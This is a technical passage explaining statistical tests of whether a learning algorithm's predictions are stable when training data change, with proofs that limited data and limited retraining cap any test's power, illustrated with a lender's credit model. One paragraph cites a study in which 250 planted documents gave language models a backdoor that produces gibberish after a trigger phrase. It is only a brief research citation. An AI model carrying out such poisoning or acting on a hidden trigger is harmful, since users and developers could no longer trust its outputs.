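Bootstrap samples also differ from real ones because they contain duplicates. Mendelson, Zuluaga and colleagues (2016), in *What is the distribution of the number of unique original items*, work out how many distinct records to expect. The probability that all n draws miss a given record is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 1/e, or 37%. A sample of 10,000 therefore contains only about 6,300 different borrowers. Mendelson and colleagues suggest viewing this as a reduction in the effective size of the training set, and note that duplicates have no effect on some algorithms, such as nearest neighbours with continuous data.

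A bootstrap sample contains fewer distinct records, which should make an algorithm look less stable. But it also contains duplicates, and removing one copy of a record changes nothing if another copy remains. For the 1-NN rule with n = 100 and coin-flip labels, the true instability rate is 0.50%. In bootstrap samples from 100 records, the removed point matters only if it is the closest to the test point and has no second copy. The average rate is then about 0.29%, so here the bootstrap makes the algorithm look considerably more stable than it is. For an algorithm that is sensitive to the size of its training set, the bootstrap could instead make it look less stable than it is.

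Riley and Collins's procedure compares each refitted model with the original, not with a model fitted without one record. Each bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the patients, so the procedure measures a much larger disturbance than a single removal and cannot replace an estimate of δ*. Riley and Collins also note that the bootstrap covers only the population that the original sample represents, that an outlier may enter a small sample several times, and that some steps of model building are hard to automate. They would welcome more research on how well resampling performs here.

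#### Subsamples from a larger dataset

Drawing without replacement from a larger dataset avoids duplicates. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) did this with records of heart-attack patients, training each type of model 100 times on sets of 500 and of 5,000. They measured how widely each patient's estimated risk varied and how often pairs of models disagreed about a decision.

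Miller and Blume held out 10,000 of the dataset's 40,830 patients for testing. The remaining 31,000 or so could fill only six non-overlapping training sets of 5,000, so their 100 sets must overlap heavily. The results still describe what happened to these patients, but entering 100 retrainings into the binomial formula would greatly overstate the amount of independent evidence. Barber and Samworth make the same distinction when they write that complex algorithms may appear stable empirically, but that certifying their stability from limited data is known to be impossible.

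### Inventing the data: the simulated version

An analyst can also estimate the population distribution from the data, perhaps with a generative model, and then draw as many artificial training sets and test points from the estimate P̂ as the computer can handle. Unlike bootstrap samples from a small dataset, these can contain combinations of values that don't appear in the data.

Once P̂ is fixed, the simulated batches are independent, so the binomial reasoning applies to them. An analyst who simulates 299 batches and finds them all clean may conclude that the algorithm is (ε, 0.01)-stable on data from P̂. Whether this conclusion extends to real borrowers depends on how closely P̂ matches P.

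The imitation has to be very accurate. If the probabilities that P̂ and P assign to any property of a single record differ by at most η, then the two instability rates can differ by up to (n + 1)η, because each trial involves n + 1 records. For n = 10,000, keeping the error below five percentage points requires an η of about 1 in 200,000. A generator that never produces foreign-currency loans gets only one record in 50,000 wrong, so it would pass almost any check of its realism, but it would hide the faulty pipeline's entire 18% instability rate.

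Most algorithms are less extreme than that, so in practice the error should usually be smaller. But the problem does appear in applied work. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) discusses simulations that help researchers decide how many patients to recruit. The details of the simulated population hardly affected the answers for overall measures of performance, as long as a few summary figures matched, but they needed more care for the variability of individual predictions. Stability tests also measure this variability, so an analyst who runs one by simulation should at least try several data generators to see whether the answer changes.

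### From a verdict to a bound

A refusal to certify discards information, because the result is the same after five clean batches as after five bad ones. Kim and Barber show how to use the test to compute an upper confidence bound on the true rate, δ*. The analyst keeps ε and the data fixed, runs the test for every δ, and reports the smallest δ such that the test certifies stability at every value from there up to 1. With probability at least 1 − α, the reported value is at least δ*.

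If no batch moved and the test makes no random draws, the upper bound on δ* is 1 − α^(1/κ). At 95% confidence, the bound is 95% with one batch, 45% with five, 26% with ten and 14% with twenty. If one of the twenty did move, the bound rises to about 22%. A bound of 45% is weak for 50,000 records, but reporting it is more useful than reporting "not certified" because readers can see how weak the evidence is.

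The same construction can bound ε when δ is fixed. Suppose the lender accepts that 10% of movements may exceed ε and wants to find ε. It runs 29 batches and takes the largest movement. If that is 0.013, the lender can state with 95% confidence that the algorithm is (0.013, 0.1)-stable. The bound fails only if all 29 movements fall below the level that one movement in ten exceeds, which has probability at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. With 50 batches, the lender could use the second-largest movement instead. With fewer than 29, this method gives no finite bound at this confidence level.

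The lender has to choose in advance whether to fix ε or δ. If it picked the best-sounding combination after looking at all the movements, the 95% figure would no longer apply.

The limits on power also apply to bounds on δ*, because any valid bound can be converted into a test. A black-box method that produced low bounds more often than the binomial test certifies stability would give a more powerful test, which Kim and Barber's proof rules out.

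### Turning the test around

A team that mainly wants to detect severe instability in a pipeline, rather than prove stability, can swap the hypotheses. It then assumes that δ* ≤ δ and raises an alarm only if the predictions change more often than they plausibly would under a stable algorithm. The error rate α now limits false alarms. The figures below are calculated from the binomial formula, not measured in experiments.

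With κ = 5 batches and δ = α = 0.05, the probability of at least one change for an algorithm at the limit is 23%, above the allowed 5%, but the probability of two or more is only 2.3%. The test therefore raises an alarm at two or more changes. It does so 81% of the time for an algorithm with δ* = 0.5. With the same batches and settings, the certifying test would approve a perfectly stable algorithm at most 6.5% of the time.

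With a single batch, too, instability is easier to detect than stability is to certify. If the prediction moves, the team may declare the algorithm unstable, because at δ = 0.05 this would happen to a stable algorithm at most 5% of the time. This test detects an algorithm with δ* = 0.5 half the time. If the prediction doesn't move, the team has learned almost nothing, and the power to certify a perfectly stable algorithm is 5.3%.

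Detecting instability is easier than confirming stability because a stable algorithm's predictions should rarely change. If the true rate of change were 5%, two changes in five batches would be very unlikely. But seeing no changes in five batches is only weak evidence of a low rate, since an algorithm that changes 20% of its predictions would produce that result about a third of the time.

However, the test reliably detects only severe instability. With five batches, it detects an algorithm with δ* = 0.2 about 26% of the time, and one with δ* = 0.1, twice the permitted rate, only 8% of the time. A five-batch test that finds no instability is therefore only weak evidence that the algorithm is stable.

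The team also cannot improve its odds by searching for training sets on which the algorithm behaves badly and counting those. (ε, δ)-stability permits rare failures, so to show that failures are too common, the team must draw training sets from the population without selecting them for their effect. The search is still a legitimate black-box procedure and a sensible way to find bugs.

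## How limited data caps the power of every test

Kim and Barber prove that, in a wide range of cases, no black-box test can do better than the binomial test with the same data, even with much more computing power. This holds even though the binomial test uses little of the freedom open to a black-box test.

### The limit

Theorem 2 of Kim and Barber covers every black-box test with assumption-free validity at level α. If an algorithm is (ε, δ)-stable and its true instability rate is δ*, then

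probability that the test certifies it ≤ α · ((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ))^κ,

where κ is the smaller of N_ℓ/n and (N_ℓ + N_u)/(n + 1). If the right-hand side is above 1, the theorem sets no limit. The number of training runs does not appear in the formula, and the theorem holds even for a test that retrains the algorithm infinitely often.

This is also the formula for the binomial test's power, so wherever that formula applies and κ is a whole number, no valid black-box test has more power than the binomial test. If κ is not a whole number, the limit is slightly higher than the binomial test's power. For example, a lender with 19,000 labelled records and n = 10,000 has κ = 1.9, which limits power to 6.1% for α = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and δ* = 0. The records fill only one batch for the binomial test, so its power is 5.6%.

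The gap can be larger when data are plentiful. With κ = 50, δ = 0.1 and δ* = 5%, the limit is 75%, while the binomial test's power is only 33%. The theorem does not show whether another test could do better in that range. It is most informative when κ is small, which is also when a team would most want a better test.

The limit applies to each stable algorithm separately, however simple. For example, suppose an analyst with 1,000 labelled records wants to certify, at n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, an algorithm that ignores its data and always predicts 0. Even if the analyst trains it a million times and gets 0 every time, a valid test can certify it with probability at most 5.6%. Reading the code would reveal that the algorithm is stable, but the analyst cannot read it and has to allow for the possibility that it does something else on data nobody has tried.

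### A label that the test never tries

The proof starts from any stable algorithm A with a distribution P and constructs a second pair, A′ and P′, which is unstable but which the analyst will probably mistake for the first. A valid test certifies the second pair as stable with probability at most α. If the two pairs usually produce the same results, the test cannot certify the first pair with probability much higher than α.

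#### Choosing the label

Suppose each of the lender's labels is the share of a loan that the borrower repaid, which can be any number between 0 and 1. Across its rounds, the test trains the algorithm on labels from the data and perhaps on labels that the analyst invents. We need a label, y\*, that has zero probability of appearing in any round.

Such a label exists because no list can contain every number between 0 and 1. Each round uses a finite training set, and we can number the rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on, so we can also number all the places where a label appears. In any one place, at most ten values can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most 100 can have a probability of 1/100 or more, and so on. All the values with a positive probability of appearing anywhere therefore fit in a single list, and some number between 0 and 1 is not on it.

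We choose y\* after the analyst has fixed the design of the test but before anyone draws the data. An analyst who learned y\* could add it to the test, but the new test would have some other label that it never tries.

#### Building the second algorithm

A′ makes the same predictions as A unless the training set has exactly n examples and at least one of them has the label y\*. In that case, A′ computes what A would predict after removing each example in turn, adds 1 + ε to the largest of these predictions, and outputs the result.

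Removing any example from such a training set leaves n − 1 examples, and at that size A′ is the same as A. The prediction therefore drops by at least 1 + ε whichever example we remove, even if the set contains only one y\*. This matters because the definition of stability removes an example at random. If the prediction changed only when we removed the y\* example, a random removal would rarely change it, and the instability rate would stay very low.

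The extra 1 + ε can push a lender's score above 1, which the theorem allows because it covers algorithms with any real-valued predictions. If scores had to stay between 0 and 1, A′ could instead output 0 or 1, whichever is farther from A's prediction. For small ε, this would have much the same effect if A's predictions after different removals roughly agree, as they mostly do for a stable algorithm.

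#### Making the label rare

On data from P, A′ is as stable as A because y\* never appears, so we also have to change the distribution. We draw a record from P′ by drawing one from P and then, with a small probability c, replacing its label with y\*. The borrowers' descriptions stay the same.

For A′ and P′, a prediction stays within ε only if none of the n training examples has the label y\* and the original algorithm's prediction would also have stayed within ε. The first condition holds with probability (1 − c)ⁿ and the second with probability 1 − δ*, independently of the first. The instability rate of the second pair is therefore

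1 − (1 − δ*)(1 − c)ⁿ,

and the pair is unstable once this exceeds δ. That happens when c is greater than 1 − ((1 − δ)/(1 − δ*))^(1/n).

With n = 1,000, δ = 0.1 and δ* = 0, a value of c just above 1.05 in 10,000 is enough. Each record is then very unlikely to have the label, but a training set of 1,000 has slightly more than a 10% chance of containing at least one record that does. If A already has an instability rate of 5%, which is half the limit, c only needs to be about 0.54 in 10,000.

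#### Comparing the two verdicts

Suppose the analyst runs the same test on both algorithms, with the same data from P and the same random choices. The analyst picks the first training set before seeing any results, so it is the same for both algorithms. It doesn't contain y\*, so A and A′ return the same fitted model. The second training set can depend only on the data, the random choices and the first round's results, so it is also the same for both. The same reasoning applies to every later round, so the test reaches the same verdict on both algorithms with probability 1. Adapting each round to earlier results therefore doesn't help the analyst tell the algorithms apart.

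The last step is to move from P to P′. We can draw both data sets together by first drawing N_ℓ records from P and then deciding at random, for each record, whether to replace its label. With probability (1 − c)^N_ℓ we replace none of them, and the two data sets are the same. Whether this happens has nothing to do with the test's verdict on the original data. It follows that

P(test certifies A′ on data from P′) ≥ P(test certifies A on data from P) · (1 − c)^N_ℓ.

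The left-hand side is at most α, because A′ with P′ is unstable and the test is valid. Dividing by (1 − c)^N_ℓ gives a limit on the power:

P(test certifies A on data from P) ≤ α/(1 − c)^N_ℓ.

As c approaches its smallest allowed value, this expression approaches α · ((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ))^(N_ℓ/n), the part of Theorem 2 that comes from labelled data.

In the numerical example, a sample of 1,000 records misses the rare label about 90% of the time. If the test certified the stable algorithm with probability 20%, it would certify the unstable one with probability at least about 18%, which exceeds the permitted 5%. To stay within that limit, the test's power can be at most 5%/0.9, or about 5.6%.

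More data raise the limit on a test's power because the rare label is more likely to appear in the sample. A sample of 5,000 has about a 59% chance of missing the label, so the limit rises to 8.5%. With a sample of 29,000, that chance falls below 5%. An analyst who sees no odd label in that much data has real evidence that none is common enough to matter, and the theorem no longer limits the test's power for a perfectly stable algorithm.

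### A rare input

The same argument works with the description instead of the label. Choose a description x\* that the test will never use, such as one particular income written out to infinitely many decimal places. Let P′ produce x\* with a small probability c, and let A′ differ from A if x\* describes any of the n training examples or the new applicant.

Each trial now has n + 1 chances to include x\*, because the test point counts as well. The available data also have more chances to include it, because unlabelled records have descriptions. The probability that x\* is absent from the data is (1 − c)^(N_ℓ + N_u), and the same steps as before give a limit with exponent (N_ℓ + N_u)/(n + 1). Both limits hold, so power cannot exceed the lower one.

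Suppose a lender has 1,000 labelled records and 9,000 unlabelled ones, with n = 1,000. If δ = 0.1 and δ* = 0, the rare input limits power to 14%, but the rare label limits it to 5.6%. Another million unlabelled applications would not raise the 5.6% limit, because they contain no labels that could show whether y\* occurs.

Having no unlabelled data reduces the maximum power only slightly. The lender's 50,000 labelled records then fill only four complete batches of 10,001, so the binomial test's maximum power falls from 8.5% to 7.6%. The theorem's limit barely changes, because 50,000/10,001 is almost exactly 5.

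### Why more retraining does not help

A team with a single training set can still retrain by leaving out each record in turn, drawing thousands of bootstrap samples, or fitting a generative model and simulating new borrowers. None of these methods raises the limit, because the proof covers every such procedure. Leave-one-out sets and bootstrap samples contain only labels from the original data. A simulator can produce new labels, but y\* is defined as a value it has no chance of producing.

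An intuitive leave-one-out test can fail badly. Suppose the team has 1,000 records, removes each one in turn, and certifies the algorithm if no prediction moves by more than ε. The team trains 1,001 models, and the perfectly stable algorithm passes every comparison. With A′ and P′, every comparison also passes whenever the data contain no y\*, which is about 90% of the time. The team would therefore certify an unstable algorithm about 90% of the time, when the limit was supposed to be 5%.

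The team has learned from those 1,001 models how sensitive the algorithm is on this training set, and if the predictions had changed, it would have found a problem worth investigating. But the definition of stability also covers training sets the team could have drawn but didn't, and the team can learn what those contain only from new data.

Using smaller training sets does not avoid the limit either. In the proof, A′ behaves exactly like A at every size except n, so results from smaller sets cannot distinguish the two. Extrapolating from small sets may be reasonable for a particular algorithm, but the team would need a reason from outside the test to think so.

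### Training on all the data

Most teams train their final model on all the labelled data they have. In that case n = N_ℓ and, with at least one unlabelled record, κ = 1. The limit on power becomes α(1 − δ*)/(1 − δ), which is at most α/(1 − δ). The table gives this limit for a perfectly stable algorithm with α = 0.05, along with the frequency that a rare label would need when n = 1,000.

| Allowed instability (δ) | Label frequency needed, per 10,000 records | Chance that the data miss the label | Highest possible power |
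|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 99% | 5.05% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 95% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1.05 | 90% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 2.2 | 80% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 6.9 | 50% | 10% |

At the stricter standards, which are the ones worth certifying, the best possible test has barely more than the 5% power that a team could get by certifying at random. Instability caused by a rarer label is enough to violate a stricter standard, and such a label is less likely to appear in the data.

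The binomial test reaches all these limits with two training runs, one on all n records and one on n − 1 of them. Kim and Barber call this surprising, since one would expect more runs on carefully chosen data to increase the test's power.

A certificate obtained in this way is very weak evidence of stability. If a team thought its pipeline equally likely to be perfectly stable or just over the 10% limit, a certificate would raise the probability that it is stable from 50% to only about 53%.

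Collecting more data does not help if the team then trains on all of it, because the limit depends on the ratio of the available data to n. A company that trains on a billion records therefore faces the same limit as one that trains on 1,000, if both have the same ratio. We might expect an algorithm to become more stable as n grows, with δ* falling towards zero, but the limit also affects whether a test can confirm this. Luo and Barber point out that if the data available for testing grow only in proportion to n, a valid test cannot even establish that δ* is below a fixed constant.

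Kim and Barber regard the theorem as discouraging only for some purposes. A researcher who wants to understand how an algorithm behaves may be content to study it at a small n, where κ will be large if there is enough data. The theorem is much more discouraging for someone who needs stability at full size to justify another method, such as a jackknife margin of error around the final model's predictions. Holding back data for a stability test would increase κ but make the final model less accurate.

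### Which premises the proof needs

The proof relies on a value that the test never tries, which is easy to find when there are too many possible values to list. Kim and Barber show that it is enough for either the labels or the descriptions to have that many possible values, although the limit then uses only the corresponding part of κ. If the lender's label is simply "repaid" or "not repaid", the labels can't supply an untried value, but the incomes still can. In the earlier example with 1,000 labelled and 9,000 unlabelled records, relying on incomes alone raises the limit from 5.6% to 14%. If labels and descriptions can both take only finitely many values, this proof fails, because a test that runs without limit could try every possible data set.

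A computer stores every number with finite precision, so real data always have finitely many possible values. Kim and Barber expected this to make little practical difference, since trying every value would be infeasible. Luo and Barber later showed that for tests that must stop after finitely many rounds, the limit holds whenever the set of possible labels is infinite, even if it is countable. Knowing only that the labels are discrete doesn't help. An analyst who doesn't know which values can occur can't rule out y\*, so the original limit still holds.

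The proof also assumes that records are independent draws from one distribution. Dropping this assumption would not loosen the limit, because a test that is valid for both dependent and independent data is still subject to Theorem 2 when the data are independent. To gain power, the analyst needs stronger assumptions, which rule out more possibilities.

The limit also does not depend on whether the two training runs share a seed. Kim and Barber prove the same formula for stability with independent seeds and for stability under the most favourable link between seeds, with δ* measured under the corresponding definition. The proof needs only a small change to the construction of A′. Because the run on n − 1 examples may use a different seed, the prediction from A′ has to exceed nearly all the predictions that run could produce, not just the one from the shared seed.

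The remaining premise is that the test must be valid for every algorithm, including A′. A test that had to be valid for fewer algorithms might have more power, although Kim and Barber found that knowing only the form of the fitted models, for instance that they are all linear, makes almost no difference.

### Is the second algorithm too contrived?

Nobody would deliberately write a pipeline that checks whether it has exactly 1,000 records, looks for one particular number among the labels, and then spoils its predictions. A practitioner could reasonably object that a test should be judged on algorithms people use, and that failing to rule out A′ matters little.

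Assumption-free validity requires a false-certification rate of at most α for every algorithm, including A′. An analyst who dismisses A′ is assuming something about the code. The assumption may well be true, but no result from the test can support it, because A and A′ give the same results in every round. The analyst would be relying on knowledge of how people write software, and the 5% figure would hold only if that knowledge were correct. It is better to state this assumption openly than to present the certificate as if it needed none.

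How closely real pipelines resemble A′ also matters. Special values are common in real data. *Data Smells in Public Datasets* (2022) describes the common practice of marking missing entries with a number such as −9999, chosen because it is unlikely to occur in real life. Software that doesn't recognise the code will treat it as a measurement. *ITU-DESC* (2026) develops a dementia risk score from the British health database UK Biobank, which usually stores answers such as "Prefer not to answer" as −1 or −3. A model might group these with a genuine answer such as 0 for "No difficulty". The developers replaced almost four million such codes across 1,336 variables. They could not remove all negative numbers, because some were real answers, such as −10 for "Less than a year".

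Codes like these can distort a model, but they rarely cause the kind of instability the proof relies on. Suppose a lender's pipeline rescales each borrower's debt-to-income ratio using the smallest and largest values in the training set. One entry of −9999 would squeeze the ordinary ratios into a tiny part of the scale and might change every prediction. Removing that record would reverse the change, but removing any other record would have little effect. If one record in 10,000 has the code, a random removal takes out such a record only 0.01% of the time. In A′, a label of about the same rarity produces an instability rate of 10% at n = 1,000, because every removal matters once the label is present.

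Results about highly influential data points have the same limitation. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) developed a fast way to search for the few observations whose removal would most change a study's conclusion. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, they found that removing one household out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profit. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed which model came first on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' preferences. Both results come from searching for the most damaging removal. Removing one household at random would pick the influential Mexican household once in 16,500 tries on average, so that household alone adds only about 0.006 percentage points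 to an instability rate. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted 250 documents in the training data of language models of several sizes, which made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Planting 100 documents was not enough, so this effect requires many training points.

A natural algorithm more like A′ would need a rare record that makes the model sensitive to the removal of other records. This might happen when training depends on the order of the data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on training the OLMo 2 language models, found that documents with long repeated sequences often coincided with spikes in the training loss. The same sequence could coincide with a spike under one ordering of the data but not after a reshuffle. If removing any record reshuffles the rest, even under the same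 seed, one such document could make the result depend on every removal. This mechanism is possible but not known to occur, and a spike during training may not change the final predictions by more than ε.

The objection is therefore fair for typical software. Most algorithms are probably much less prone to hidden instability than A′, and retrainings that reveal no instability are some reason to expect stable predictions. But this is a judgement about software in general, and the theorem shows that limited data cannot turn it into a guarantee about a particular pipeline whose code the tester has not read.

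Bahadur and Savage studied a similar problem in 1956, with confidence intervals for an average. Suppose a bank estimates its average loss from 1,000 loans, and each loan has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 10 billion. That possibility adds 100,000 to the true average, but 99% of samples of 1,000 loans contain no such loss. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general result: if the values have no known bound, no method that works for every distribution can always return an interval of finite length. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) traces related results to Bahadur and Savage's work, including cases where a test's power cannot exceed its false-positive rate.

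People still calculate averages with margins of error because they usually assume that no such enormous value exists. Sometimes they can justify this, as when a bank knows that it cannot lose more than it lent. A similar bound on a pipeline's predictions does not solve the problem of testing stability. Even if every score lies between 0 and 1, a rare record can move one by 0.3, far more than the lender's ε of 0.02. The analyst would need a bound on how much a rare record can change the fitted model, and cannot get one by running the pipeline on ordinary data.

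## How a limited number of retrainings caps power

Kim and Barber's limit on power comes from the data alone and holds even with unlimited retraining. In practice, computing time is also limited. Luo and Barber (2024, revised 2025) prove a limit that depends on the amount of retraining and applies however much data the analyst has. They also extend the data limits to records with finitely many possible values, such as income bands and yes-or-no answers.

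### The training budget

The training budget, B_train, is the total number of data points that the analyst may feed to the algorithm across all training runs in a test. With n = 10,000, a budget of 50,000 points allows five runs at full size or 50 runs on 1,000 points each. The budget doesn't limit anything else, including how much analysis goes into choosing the next data set.

Theorem 1 of Luo and Barber concerns any test with assumption-free validity at level α. If an algorithm is (ε, δ)-stable with instability rate δ*, the test certifies it with probability at most α times the smallest of these three terms:

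- computation: ((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ))^(B_train/n)
- labels: ((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ))^(N_ℓ/n), divided by 1 − min{B_train/|Y|, 1}
- inputs: ((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ̃))^((N_ℓ + N_u)/n), divided by 1 − min{B_train/|X|, 1}

Here |Y| is the number of possible labels, |X| is the number of possible descriptions, and δ̃ = min{δ(1 + 1/(en)), 1}, with e ≈ 2.718. A term whose denominator is zero sets no limit.

The computation term has the same form as the power of the binomial test, with the number of full-size runs in place of the number of batches. Each of the other two terms is a data limit from the previous section divided by the share of labels or descriptions that cannot be tried within the budget. If there are infinitely many labels, that share is 1 and the term equals the earlier limit.

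#### Where the divisor comes from

Suppose a lender's labels are the amounts repaid in whole dollars, with a million possible values. The lender has 10,000 labelled records, a million unlabelled ones and a budget of 500,000 points. We set n = 10,000 and, as in most examples below, take δ = 0.1, α = 0.05 and a perfectly stable algorithm.

The rare-label argument shows that the test has at most a 5.6% chance of certifying the algorithm without trying a given amount. Its 500,000 points can cover at most half of the amounts, so whenever the test certifies the algorithm, at least half of the amounts are untried. Averaged over all amounts, the chance of certifying the algorithm without trying a given amount is therefore at least half the test's power. That average is at most 5.6%, so the power is at most 11%.

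#### The correction to δ

The input term contains δ̃ because Luo and Barber let the analyst read the formula of each fitted model. If the second algorithm, A′, misbehaved whenever the new applicant had the rare description x\*, the analyst might see this in the formula. A′ therefore misbehaves only when x\* is in the training set, which makes it slightly less unstable, and δ̃ corrects for this. With δ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the correction is about four in a million.

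Luo and Barber prove a fourth limit for an analyst who can only request predictions at chosen points. It uses δ without the correction and has the exponent (N_ℓ + N_u)/(n + 1), as in Kim and Barber's theorem. In this case, the points where the analyst requests predictions count towards the descriptions tried.

### Hiding the failure in the seed

The proof of the computation term again compares a stable algorithm A with an unstable one that the analyst will probably mistake for A. This time the unstable algorithm's behaviour depends on the seed, and the population stays the same.

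Suppose A is a perfectly stable algorithm and the budget allows five full-size runs. The possible seeds are divided into 1,000 sets of equal probability, and 101 of these sets, chosen at random, are bad. A′ is identical to A unless it trains on exactly n examples with a seed from a bad set. In that case it inflates its predictions as in the rare-label proof, so removing any example changes them by more than ε.

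A random seed falls in a bad set 10.1% of the time, so A′ is unstable no matter which 101 sets are bad. A valid test therefore certifies A′ as stable with probability at most 5%.

Now run the test on the original algorithm, A. Its five runs can use seeds from at most five of the 1,000 sets. We chose the bad sets without regard to the test, so the probability that it avoids all of them is at least

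(899/1000) · (898/999) · (897/998) · (896/997) · (895/996) ≈ 58.7%.

If the test avoids the bad sets, A and A′ return the same fitted model in every run and get the same verdict. Therefore

P(test certifies A) × 0.587 ≤ P(test certifies A′) ≤ 5%,

and the power is at most 8.5%. Choosing the seeds cleverly does not help, because any five sets are equally likely to include a bad one.

If A already has an instability rate of δ*, Luo and Barber divide the seeds so that A has the same rate on every set. The bad sets must then make up slightly more than (δ − δ*)/(1 − δ*) of the total. As the number of sets grows, the probability that k runs avoid every bad set approaches ((1 − δ)/(1 − δ*))^k, where k is B_train/n rounded down. Dividing α by this probability gives the computation term.

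#### Why more data cannot make up for too few runs

Both algorithms are trained on data from the same population, so the data cannot reveal which seeds are bad. The limit would hold even if the analyst knew P exactly. A lender with 290 million labelled records has enough data for 29,000 batches of 10,000, but if it can run only five full-size trainings, its power to certify a perfectly stable algorithm is at most 8.5%. As in the rare-label proof, smaller runs do not help.

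This construction is closer to real software than the rare label was. Suppose 6% of a network's training runs collapse and return the same constant prediction for everyone, far from the usual scores. Suppose the seed shuffles n and n − 1 records into unrelated orders, so the two runs collapse independently. Exactly one of them collapses 11.3% of the time, which makes the algorithm unstable at δ = 0.1. But an analyst who makes five runs will see no collapse 73% of the time.

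*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a similar limit for explanations that rank input features by their importance to a model. It examines whether two features keep their order when the seed changes. The number of trainings needed to establish this grows with (σ/Δ)², where Δ is the average gap between the two features' scores and σ is the spread of that gap across seeds. Halving the average gap quadruples the number of trainings if the spread stays the same. The paper describes a five-model test as a fast screen, not a certifier.

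### Algorithms that ignore the seed

Ridge regression is deterministic, but the computation term still applies to it if the test must also be valid for randomised algorithms, because an analyst who gets the same model from five seeds cannot rule out getting a different one from a sixth.

If the analyst knows that the algorithm is deterministic, the test only has to be valid for deterministic algorithms. The seed argument then fails, and in extreme cases the limit on power does too. For example, if every record in the population were identical, there would be only one possible training set of size n and one of size n − 1, so training once on each would show whether the algorithm is stable.

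Theorem 2 of Luo and Barber rules out such cases by requiring every record value to have a probability below 20%. The proof uses the make-up of the training set in place of the seed. It divides the possible records into six groups, which could be income bands, and counts how many of the n training records fall into each. With n = 10,000, there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ possible lists of six counts. A′ misbehaves on a random selection of these lists, slightly more than 10% of them if δ = 0.1 and δ* = 0.

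The condition on record values ensures that no list is too common. If the six groups are equally likely, even the most common list has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. The bad lists therefore have almost exactly the intended total probability, and A′ is almost certainly unstable. An analyst who makes five runs, on real or invented data, tries at most five lists and probably misses all the bad ones.

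The resulting limit on power replaces δ with δ + 1/n and adds to α a small term that shrinks to zero as n grows. For six equally likely groups and five runs, the limit is 9.0% at n = 100 and 8.5% at n = 10,000, the latter being the same as for randomised algorithms. The two data terms do not change, because their proofs do not use the seed.

### How far five trainings go with the binomial test

Luo and Barber compare their limit with the power of the binomial test, which they allow B_train/n batches if data are plentiful. By this count, a budget of five full-size trainings allows five batches and gives a power of 8.5%, exactly the limit. They conclude that the test is nearly optimal when the budget is small compared with the numbers of possible labels and descriptions.

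This batch count does not fit their definition of the budget. Each batch involves training one model on n points and another on n − 1, so it uses 2n − 1 points. Kim and Barber likewise count two runs per batch. The budget allows only B_train/(2n − 1) batches, rounded down, so a budget of five full-size trainings is enough for two batches. (Luo and Barber also count n descriptions per batch instead of n + 1, which leaves out the test point, but this rarely matters.) The table gives the corrected figures for a perfectly stable algorithm with unlimited data, n = 10,000, δ = 0.1 and α = 0.05.

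| Full-size trainings in the budget | Limit from Theorem 1 | Batches the budget pays for | Power of the binomial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2% | 1 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 8.5% | 2 | 6.2% |
| 10 | 14% | 5 | 8.5% |
| 20 | 41% | 10 | 14% |
| 29 | none | 14 | 22% |
| 58 | none | 29 | 100% |

When computing time is limited, the binomial test therefore needs about twice the budget that Luo and Barber's comparison implies, and the claimed near-match does not hold. At 29 trainings, the theorem sets no limit on power, but the binomial test certifies a perfectly stable algorithm only 22% of the time. The comparison is unaffected when data are limited and the budget covers two runs per batch.

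The mismatch arises because the theorem's limit is too high. The published proof considers only algorithms that misbehave at size n, but the same argument works at size n − 1. Suppose A's scores lie between 0 and 1, and let A′ output 2 + ε when it trains on n − 1 examples with a bad seed. Runs at size n cannot reveal this, so a test needs enough runs at both sizes. If the test has five runs and fixes in advance how many to make at each size, one size gets at most two. The test's power is then at most 0.05/0.9², or 6.2%, which the binomial test achieves. The same reasoning reproduces the other figures in the last column, so the binomial test still makes the best use of a small budget among tests that fix their numbers of runs in advance.

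### Yes-or-no labels with real-valued inputs

Many classifiers predict a yes-or-no answer from measurements. Suppose the lender records only whether each borrower repaid, but its descriptions of borrowers include exact incomes and debts. It has 10,000 labelled records and 40,000 unlabelled applications. With n = 10,000, it can run at most 100 full-size trainings.

The label term sets no limit, because a single training set can include both labels. The computation term sets none either, since 100 trainings are far more than 29. But there are infinitely many possible descriptions, so the input term limits power to 0.05/0.9⁵, or 8.5%, and more trainings would not raise that limit. This extends Kim and Barber's limit for untried descriptions to analysts who can read the fitted models.

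As Kim and Barber expected, finite precision makes almost no difference. If income and debt are each recorded in whole cents up to a million dollars, there are about 10¹⁶ possible pairs. With a limit of a million points, a test could try only one in ten billion of them.

The binomial test's power here is only 5.6%, below 8.5%, because the labelled records fill only one batch. The lender could invent labels for the unlabelled applications to make more training sets, but δ* depends on the labels the population would actually produce. The theorem leaves open whether some other test could use the unlabelled applications to reach 8.5%.

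### A table small enough to search

Now suppose that a record contains only the borrower's income band, which is one of three, and whether they repaid. There are six types of record, and if the order of the records doesn't matter, a training set is a list of six counts. There are 53,130 possible training sets of size n = 20 and 42,504 of size 19. If the algorithm is deterministic, an analyst can run it on all 95,634 of them, which uses about 1.9 million data points. At a hundredth of a second per run, this takes about 16 minutes.

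The analyst then knows everything relevant about the algorithm at these sizes. If no removal moves any prediction by more than ε, then δ* is zero for every population, and the analyst can certify the algorithm without any real records or risk of error. The binomial test would need 29 batches, or 580 labelled records, to certify it every time.

If some removals move predictions by more than ε, the instability rate δ* depends on how common the affected training sets are. The analyst can calculate δ* for any population, so the only unknown is how common each type of record is. The analyst can validly use real records to find the populations consistent with the data at 95% confidence, and certify stability only if δ* is at most δ for all of them.

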